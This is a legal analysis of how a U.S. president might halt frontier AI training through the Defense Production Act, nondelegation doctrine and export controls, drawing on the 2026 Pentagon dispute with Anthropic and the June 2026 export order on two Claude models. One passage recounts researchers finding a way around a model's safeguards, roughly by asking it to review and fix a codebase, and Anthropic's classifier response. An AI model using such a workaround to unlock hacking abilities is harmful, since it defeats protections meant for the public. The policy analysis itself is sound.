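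The tariff challengers also made a nondelegation argument, but no U.S. Supreme Court justice relied on it. Kavanaugh warned that accepting it would invalidate most of the president's other powers under IEEPA, including asset freezes and embargoes. Gorsuch replied in a footnote that any looser nondelegation test should likewise apply only where the president has powers of his own. Under the steel seizure case, a halt on private AI training in the United States falls outside those powers. A lower court would probably still hesitate to strike down a defense statute that has been in force, with renewals, since 1950.

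### Thomas's line between rights and privileges

Justice Thomas's separate dissent in the tariff case, which no other justice joined, would have courts ask what kind of power Congress delegated instead of how much guidance it gave. In his view, Congress may never delegate "core legislative power", which he defines as the power to make rules that set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property, but may freely delegate its other powers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, explains that under this approach those other powers affect at most "mere privileges".

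He bases this on the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress the legislative power, and on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that the government will not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. He traces that guarantee to Magna Carta and to the *Case of Proclamations* (1611). King James I had issued a proclamation against new buildings in London, and Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the king could not create an offence without Parliament.

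Thomas's limit on handing over power does not cover foreign trade. The British king had much power over such trade, and Thomas argues that Americans at the founding regarded importing as a privilege that the government could refuse or charge for. Early Congresses also let presidents borrow up to $12 million and raise 2,000 troops at their discretion. Thomas would therefore let Congress give the president the power to set tariffs. The limit does cover trade between the states, because Congress regulates it with rules that can deprive people of their property or freedom.

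Gorsuch objected that Article I lists Congress's powers without sorting them into two classes, and that the founders used the word "legislative" for many of the powers Thomas would let Congress give away. He added that *Panama Refining* concerned both interstate and foreign trade, and the Court did not distinguish between them. Another Notice & Comment post criticizes Thomas for taking his definition of legislative power from the Due Process Clause instead of from Article I's list.

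### A Texas company and its own computers

The domestic ban in the example order appears to fall within the power that Thomas says Congress cannot delegate. It is a general rule of private conduct, and the DPA punishes wilful violations with fines or imprisonment. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist on whom Thomas relies, described property as the free use and enjoyment of what a person has acquired, subject only to the law of the land. A company that trains a model on its own machines in Texas is using its property in that sense. Its chips may come from abroad, and Thomas would let the government put conditions on importing them, but the company has already bought and installed them. The president's ban on new training runs also looks much like the king's ban on new buildings, which Coke rejected.

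On this reasoning, even an explicit statute would not support the order if it left the president to decide what to forbid. Thomas wrote that Congress cannot delegate core powers even when it does so unambiguously. He would object far less to the export letters and the IEEPA limits, because they govern dealings with foreigners.

The government would reply that Congress may delegate its power to raise and support armies, and that the DPA serves that purpose. That reply is weak because the order supplies the army with nothing. The government could make a better argument from *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, where only Thomas would have fully upheld the detention. He deferred to the president's judgment in war even though the detention plainly deprived Hamdi of liberty. A president who tied the halt to an armed conflict could hope for similar deference. Without that link, Thomas is more likely to vote against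 the domestic ban than his support for the tariffs suggests.

Congress could reduce the problem by making the main choices itself. Gorsuch accepts laws in which Congress sets the policy and the executive finds the facts that trigger it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to that model than the DPA does, because Congress would define the catastrophic risk that the secretary of commerce has to find. The secretary would still have to judge how likely the harm was, but a court could check that judgment against a standard Congress had written for AI.

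## The Defense Production Act as a means of stopping AI training

The example order's ban on domestic training depends on the DPA, mainly 50 U.S.C. § 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*). A president could use this section to claim computing time ahead of a developer, ration the chips a developer needs, or forbid a training run. These methods require different findings and have different weaknesses.

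### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

Under the priority clause, the president may require a company to perform a contract before its other work if the president deems the contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, according to Rozenshtein. The clause excludes employment contracts, so a president could not use it to assign a developer's researchers to a government project.

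The Defense Production Act lets the president require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept a government contract and perform it, so that suppliers can't avoid priority orders by refusing the government's business. An order to halt training gives a company no work to perform. The government could try writing a contract that pays a developer not to train, but Congress allowed the president to compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority" over other contracts, and a developer doesn't have to put one contract ahead of others to stay idle.

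The example order relies on allocation because allocation does not depend on a contract. Congress added "services" to the clause in 1991, which matters for AI because many developers rent computing time from cloud companies instead of owning the machines.

Another clause lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. A president might consider using it against large training runs because they use a great deal of electricity, but an order meant to stop dangerous models would have a different purpose. The president would also have to find that the things allocated are scarce, critical and essential to producing or conserving energy, and that there is no other reasonable way to reach the goal.

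### The limit on controlling the civilian market

Section 4511(b) restricts all these powers except the energy clause, which has similar conditions of its own. The president may not use them to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that:

1. the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense; and
2. the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

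Congress added this limit in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the 1953 law kept the powers for defense production but generally ended them for the civilian market, except in shortages. The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the two findings as a condition for any use of the priority and allocation powers, but the statute requires the findings only for control of general distribution.

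Trump made such findings in March 2020, when he declared in one sentence that protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources for COVID-19 met the criteria. Hospitals were competing for those goods. Advanced chips may also be scarce, but the government would order a halt to reduce the number of large training runs, not to get more chips for the army. It would struggle to name a defense need for chips that the market was not meeting.

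Government lawyers would therefore try to keep the example order outside Section 4511(b). They would point out that the limit mentions only "material", while the allocation clause also lists services and facilities. They would add that the order lets anyone buy chips and restricts only what data centres may do with them. A developer would answer that the DPA's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that Trump's 2020 order treated control of medical materials as including "applicable services".

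The government probably has the better reading of Section 4511(b), but its argument that the order does not control who gets computing capacity also makes the order look less like an allocation.

### What counts as national defense, a material or a service

Congress defined the DPA's main terms broadly.

| Term | What the definition covers | What it could include in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Raw materials, components, products and supplies, with related technical information and services | Chips and servers |
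| Services | Work needed for, or incidental to, developing, producing or using an industrial resource or a critical technology item, among other things | Cloud computing, and perhaps training itself |
| Facilities | Buildings and other structures, except farms, places of worship and private homes, with services related to their use | Data centres |
| National defense | Military and energy production, aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and protection of critical infrastructure | Defense against attacks or accidents involving AI |

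A court would probably find that rented computing capacity is a service, a facility or both. The president could bring training itself under "services" by designating frontier AI as essential to the national defense, which would make it a "critical technology". But the same order would then declare the technology essential to the country's defense and stop companies from developing it.

The Act's definition of "national defense" is also broader than the term suggests, which helps the government. Its reference to "homeland security" covers only terrorism, but Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure protection in 2003. The emergency preparedness law covers disasters that result from an "accidental or man-caused event", so it doesn't require a foreign enemy. An official could argue that a halt protects power grids and hospitals from a model that escapes its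 developer's control. A developer would reply that the definition lists programmes and activities for the government to supply, and that a ban on research is not one. This reply has some force, but the developer's argument about the word "allocate" is stronger.

### The Commerce Department's rules

President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 (2012) divided the priority and allocation powers among several departments. For example, the Energy Department handles energy, and the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical supplies. The Commerce Department handles everything the order does not give to another department, including chips and computing. The Commerce Department's rules, in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, form the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

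To claim priority, an agency puts a rating on its contract. A DX rating goes ahead of a DO rating, and both go ahead of ordinary commercial work. For allocation, the rules provide three instruments:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received.
- An allotment sets the most of a material, service or facility that anyone may devote to a particular use.
- A directive makes a company take or refrain from certain actions. It may require a company to stop producing an item, or prohibit the use of a material, service or facility.

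The directive is the best support for a halt anywhere in the DPA system. But Section 700.30 of the same rules lets the department allocate only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for the national defense, or when using them would severely disrupt normal economic activity for a long time. A halt ordered because a model might be dangerous meets neither condition.

The government might argue that Section 700.30 is a policy statement that does not bind the department. That argument would be risky, because courts have generally held agencies to their own rules since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The department could instead amend the section. Section 4511(d) requires the department to set its standards for these powers through public rulemaking, which usually takes months, although it may skip the comment period if it has good cause.

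### Penalties for disobeying

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. That fine would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but general sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000, or to twice what it gained from the offence.

Executives would worry more about prison than about the Act's fine. The government may also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the order would risk much larger penalties for contempt.

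Cloud companies would have a further reason to obey. Under the DPA, no one is liable for damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company could cancel a developer's booking without owing the developer compensation, so the developer would be much more likely than the cloud company to fight the order.

### Filling data centres with defense work

A president could try to delay large training runs by using up the computing time they need, without forbidding anything:

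1. A cabinet officer determines in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The secretary of defense does this for military production, and the secretary of homeland security could do it for protecting critical infrastructure.
2. An agency places rated orders with cloud companies for time on their largest groups of linked chips, for instance to search the software of hospitals and utilities for security flaws.
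3. The companies accept the orders and postpone other customers' work as far as necessary to deliver on time.
4. Developers can no longer rent enough linked chips for a large run, so they wait.

A judge would be least likely to object to this method because it is closest to how the government already uses the DPA. It may not require the findings in Section 4511(b) unless the orders are so large that they amount to control of the market.

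The main obstacle is that the government has to pay for the computing. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, with large shares for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 was about seven times that request. A stopgap spending law could cause further delay. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law, in force until 11 December, stops the Pentagon from using its funds to start new production.

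The method also works poorly against a developer that owns its machines. Rozenshtein notes that, by default, a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not perform. A developer that sells access to its models but has never rented out computing time could refuse on that ground, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

The government must also have a real use for the computing time it orders. The rules forbid rated orders for more than the government needs, or for earlier delivery than it needs. If officials had written that they were buying computing time mainly to keep developers from using it, a challenger could cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In that case, the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived.

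### Rationing chips and computing time

A president could use set-asides and allotments to reserve part of the country's computing capacity for defense and limit how much remains for large training runs. The Commerce Department would prepare a plan that names the defense program, the capacity it needs and the likely effect on civilian customers. Under its current rules, the department would also have to show that priority orders were not enough. If the plan controlled the general distribution of chips, the president would have to approve the findings that Section 4511(b) requires.

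Reserving a share of a developer's chips for defense users resembles ordinary allocation, because a defense user receives what the developer loses. But it would slow a training run without stopping it. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, a developer with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the government reserved half the chips, the run would take about 58 days. To keep the developer below 10²⁶ operations for a full year by limiting quantity alone, the government would have to leave it with fewer than about 8,000 H100s, or even fewer of the faster chips released since.

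Taking more than nine-tenths of every large cluster would disrupt customers' use of existing models as well as frontier training, because companies use the same chips for both. Officials would also need a defense purpose for all that capacity. They would more likely limit how companies may use their chips, through an allotment that gives no computing time to training runs above the threshold. The government would then have to defend the allotment as it would an outright ban.

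### Ordering developers to stop

The simplest method is a directive prohibiting every developer and data-centre operator from conducting training runs above the threshold. The president or a cabinet officer would find that the prohibition promotes the national defense, probably as critical infrastructure protection, and the Commerce Department would issue the directive. This could take days and cost almost nothing, and the ban would apply to the developer in Texas that owns its machines.

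Halting AI training through the Defense Production Act's allocation power is the easiest method to challenge. The Commerce Department would be acting without the shortage that its rules require, so it would first have to amend those rules or persuade a court that Section 700.30 is not binding. A judge who decided that the directives controlled a civilian market would look for findings that the government could not honestly make. Even if the government resolved both problems, it would still have to convince the court that "allocate" covers a prohibition that directs nothing to anyone.

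A president could reserve, say, a tenth of the largest clusters for defense work and ban large training runs on the ground that they would compete for the remaining capacity. The ban's connection to supply would be weak if most of that capacity sat idle or went to ordinary customers.

### Wartime bans on cars and gold mining

The best case for reading "allocate" to include a ban comes from the Second World War. The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the president allocate materials and facilities in such manner, on such conditions and to such extent as he deemed necessary or appropriate "in the public interest and to promote the national defense". Congress used nearly the same words in the DPA eight years later.

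Officials had already used an earlier version of the Defense Production Act's allocation clause, contained in a 1941 law, to stop an industry's main work. In January 1942, they ordered carmakers to end civilian production. The last civilian cars left the factories in February, and the companies switched to making tanks, aircraft and trucks. The Second War Powers Act then continued the allocation power.

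In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. According to *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the order was meant to free miners and equipment for copper and other metals that the war effort needed. It is the closest wartime parallel to a halt on training because the government told the owners to stop work but never occupied the mines. The Supreme Court refused to award the owners compensation. Because the dispute was about payment, the decision is weak authority on what "allocate" means.

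*Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) is more useful on that question. Officials found that a fuel oil dealer in Washington had ignored the rationing rules and barred it from receiving oil for resale for about a year. The dealer argued that a power to allocate did not include a power to suspend a business. Justice William O. Douglas's majority opinion upheld the order because a dealer who ignores quotas wastes scarce oil that others could distribute properly. He also wrote that officials could not use the power merely to punish.

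The government could therefore argue that by 1950 "allocate" already had a settled meaning that included giving one company nothing. Justice Kavanaugh made the same kind of argument about Trump's tariffs and the Nixon import duty.

Officials also issued bans under the DPA itself. In October 1950, weeks after the act became law, the National Production Authority forbade builders to begin work on theatres and other places of entertainment, to save building materials. Like the example order, that measure stopped private companies from starting a class of project. More recently, in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

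This history weakens a developer's claim that an allocation can never be a prohibition. But each of these bans kept something scarce available for another use. The car factories made weapons, the mine order was meant to supply copper mines with workers, other dealers sold Steuart's share of the oil, and American hospitals got the masks. A halt would free a lot of computing capacity, but the government would order it because it considered the models dangerous, not because it needed the machines.

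The 1941 and 1942 laws also let the president allocate only when he was satisfied that defense needs would cause a shortage. Congress left that condition out of the DPA's allocation clause, which helps the government. But Congress added the limit on civilian markets less than two years after the ban on new theatres, so the ban is poor evidence of what the amended law allows.

### A law for increasing production

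A developer challenging the order would first argue that forbidding a leading industry's most ambitious research is hard to reconcile with the DPA's purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress stated in the act that it gives the president authorities to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base". Another of the act's findings, in Section 4502 of the U.S. Code, links military production to industry's ability to compete internationally while "maintaining adequate research and development".

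The government could respond by citing the 1950 version of the act, in which Congress declared that rearmament required curtailing civilian production. But Congress explained in the same passage that the country had to divert materials and facilities to military use. It accepted less civilian production so that the country could make more weapons, and a halt on training would not produce any weapons.

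Later changes to the act also favor the developer. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of the act's seven titles in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit. The act still contains a power to compel, but Congress had decided that the president should control much less of the peacetime economy.

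Presidents have mostly used the Act's remaining powers to increase supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* describes frequent use from 1950 to 1953 and less in the years that followed. Biden and Trump both relied heavily on the power to finance production, which Trump invoked in April 2026 to expand natural gas capacity. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. That practice supports a broad reading of "national defense", but subsidies are a poor precedent for an order banning AI training.

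Officials at two agencies have read the DPA as letting the government force a company to accept a contract for a product it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, is sceptical of this broad reading. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, he writes that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". He describes the allocation clause as the kind of language that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Baker was writing about compelled production, but his objection applies at least as strongly to a ban, because the act does not mention stopping a company from developing a technology.

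Congress did use clear words elsewhere in the same act. Section 4565 lets the president "suspend or prohibit" a foreign purchase of an American company that threatens national security, after a review and specific findings. Congress added that power in 1988, so it is only modest evidence of what "allocate" meant in 1950. But it shows how Congress writes when it wants to let the president stop a private transaction. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would probably expect wording at least that direct before it let a president stop frontier training.

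### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

The government's best-known attempt to use the DPA's compulsion powers against a frontier developer aimed to obtain an AI model rather than stop one. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to invoke the DPA if the company refused.

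Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have been making. One was for the existing model without the contractual limits. The Pentagon could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the DPA lets the president set conditions on an allocation. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of what it sold. Rozenshtein leans toward the government here, though he cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who saw no "slam dunk" for either side.

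The government would have a harder case if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests. However, the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger position under the DPA. Rozenshtein adds that forced retraining could raise unsettled free speech questions.

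Hegseth never issued the order, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court ruled on how the DPA applies to a frontier model. The episode also gives little direct support for using the DPA to halt training. Rozenshtein argues generally that a demand becomes harder to defend as it moves away from priority access to an existing product, and a ban on future models is very far from that.

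The threat may still show how a president would use the DPA. Because disobeying a DPA order is a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant within days. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. A president who wanted a pause might get one from some developers by preparing a DPA order without signing it. But a developer willing to sue could reasonably expect a better chance against a ban than Anthropic had against a demand for its existing product.

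### Whether the powers expire in December

The DPA's compulsion powers expire after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, recently for short periods. A December 2025 law moved the expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September then moved it to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

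The House has voted for a much longer extension. On 22 July it passed its annual defense bill by 216 votes to 212, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that the bill would renew the DPA through 2031. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, proposed the renewal in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would only change "2026" to "2031" in the expiry clause and so leave the allocation power as it is.

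As of 5 December, no extension past 11 December appears to have become law. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on 23 November that Congress had not yet settled fiscal 2027 spending, so another short extension is possible even if the defense bill is late.

The House renewal gives courts no guidance on whether the DPA covers AI training. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the defense bill, includes proposals on tracking Chinese AI, protecting AI data centres from spies and reducing insider threats at AI contractors, but none of the first 262 summaries connects the DPA to AI. If Congress renews the act without discussing AI training, its silence would be weak evidence of whether the act lets the government stop that training. The government could argue that Congress knew about Hegseth's threat and left the power alone, but Hegseth was not claiming a power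 to stop training.

A separate bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would change the powers themselves. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would allow use of the priority and allocation powers only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the executive branch has formally declared. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

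The example order could satisfy both conditions, since it lasts twelve months and the president declares an emergency for its IEEPA restrictions. The bill mentions AI only as a field that a new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider. It had no Senate companion in August.

If the president signed the example order on 5 December, a lapse would end the allocation power behind its domestic ban six days into the twelve-month halt. The government could still prosecute violations from those six days, because a general federal law preserves penalties under expired statutes. But it would have no clear basis for punishing a training run that began on 12 December.

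If the Defense Production Act's powers lapsed, Congress could later renew them retroactively. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, during the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Congress backdated the law that ended the first lapse to 20 October 1990. But the Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct criminal, so the government could not use a retroactive renewal to prosecute a company for a training run it started while no ban was in force.

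Section 4558 of the DPA, which would survive a lapse, could help with a pause. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies after finding conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defense against antitrust claims, which could otherwise discourage competitors from agreeing to limit their work. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Developers that already want a slower pace could use this section to agree on a pause without a dispute over the meaning of "allocate", but the agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

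## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government used export law to restrict two frontier models. It has never used the Defense Production Act to restrict one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department ended the restrictions 18 days later. The example order's "is informed" letters take the same form as the 12 June order.

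### What the law treats as an export

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence. A company needs one if BIS restricts the item for that destination, or if BIS objects to a particular buyer or use.

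Congress defined "export" in ECRA to include sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. The definition also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export" because the regulations treat it as a shipment to the person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without a green card, their employer has exported the design to India.

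BIS usually imposes new controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published broader restrictions. Anyone who wilfully violates ECRA faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to one year under the DPA.

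### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would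 not have been enough, because the licence requirement also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

Americans the order did not cover therefore lost access too. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos 5, was among those affected. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

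The shutdown went further than the letter required because Anthropic had only hours to comply. With a few months' notice, a developer could build identity checks and restore service to Americans. A twelve-month export restriction would probably not keep a model from American users the whole time.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick cited one regulation and one section of ECRA. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that finding some factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person in the world,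 as the letter did, regardless of nationality or occupation.

ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817, requires the department to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. This helps the government because Congress expressly approved this kind of letter. However, the section applies to technologies that officials have already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The government could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but asking for comments is only one step in identifying a technology.

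Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said "is informed" letters don't necessarily follow the procedure for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. He may be right about the letter itself, but his answer does not show that officials had completed the earlier step of identifying the technology.

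### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the method and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

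Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, and that the flaws found were minor and already known. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

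Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the administration had been fighting the company since February over military use of Claude. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments, but the administration has not published the evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, but it covers only the reported method and does not rule out that someone could find a worse one.

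The government would have an advantage on this question in court because judges give officials wide latitude on technical risk. A challenger could respond with evidence about motive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The example order would avoid most of this difficulty by applying to every developer above the threshold.

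### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. He wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The letter let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The letter also dropped the licence requirement for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to the terms quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

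Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about flaws in its safeguards, and computing time for joint research.

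The department therefore got a frontier developer to make changes in less than three weeks without defending its authority in court. The letter may also have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. A president who wanted a halt could use the same threat, at least against developers that depend on foreign customers.

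### Are weights, outputs or access an export?

The two models ran on Anthropic's and its partners' servers, and customers received answers instead of copies of the models. For the order to be lawful, something in that arrangement had to count as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs, and any access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden administration rule, put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*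 (2026). Commerce could still restrict weights by letter, because Section 744.22 covers items that are not on the list. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling weights would affect only the staff who handle them and any copies sent abroad.

A developer might dispute even that by comparing weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports. Weights are also numbers that a computer uses and people cannot read. However, BIS classified weights as technology in the 2025 rule, and giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

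The government's best argument for a wider restriction starts from the outputs:

1. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and they already control some tools for breaking into computers.
2. If a model tells a user how to build such a tool, its answer may itself be controlled technology.
3. The regulations say that technology can be released through a written exchange, so sending that answer to a foreign user is an export.
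4. If users can get around the model's safeguards, nobody can know in advance which request will produce such an answer. The only reliable protection is to require a licence for all foreign access.

This argument does not depend on the claim that using a model is always an export. Its last step is the weakest, because it justifies a ban on harmless requests only if the safeguards are unreliable, which Anthropic denied. Lutnick also did not make this argument in his letter. He named the models themselves but no controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Courts normally judge an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers might not be able to add this argument later.

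The alternative, treating access itself as a release of the model's technology, would conflict with BIS's long-standing view of similar services. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of computers or software as outside export controls if the customer received no code or controlled technology. In a 2016 rule, it explained that inspecting an item is a release only if doing so reveals the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user types a request and reads the reply without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

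The government could answer that models differ from ordinary software because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign colleague object code as a deemed export. Distillation still helps the government more than that comparison suggests, because it can transfer much of what makes a model valuable. But it takes a very large number of requests, so it would more easily justify limiting bulk use by suspected competitors than stopping a Canadian programmer from asking one question.

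On balance, the reading that excludes remote access is stronger. BIS's change of position in 2026 would also reduce any weight a judge gave its new interpretation. Mayer Brown notes that the three advisory opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

BIS did not claim a general power over remote use in its next major rule either. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to firms based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule limits remote computing by controlling the export and later use of hardware. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley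 Rein, concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without entirely overturning it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter to Anthropic, the House of Representatives voted to give BIS the power that the letter would rely on. The *Remote Access Security Act* would amend ECRA to let the government control "remote access", alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

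The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August, and there is no sign that the Senate had acted by 5 December. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends.

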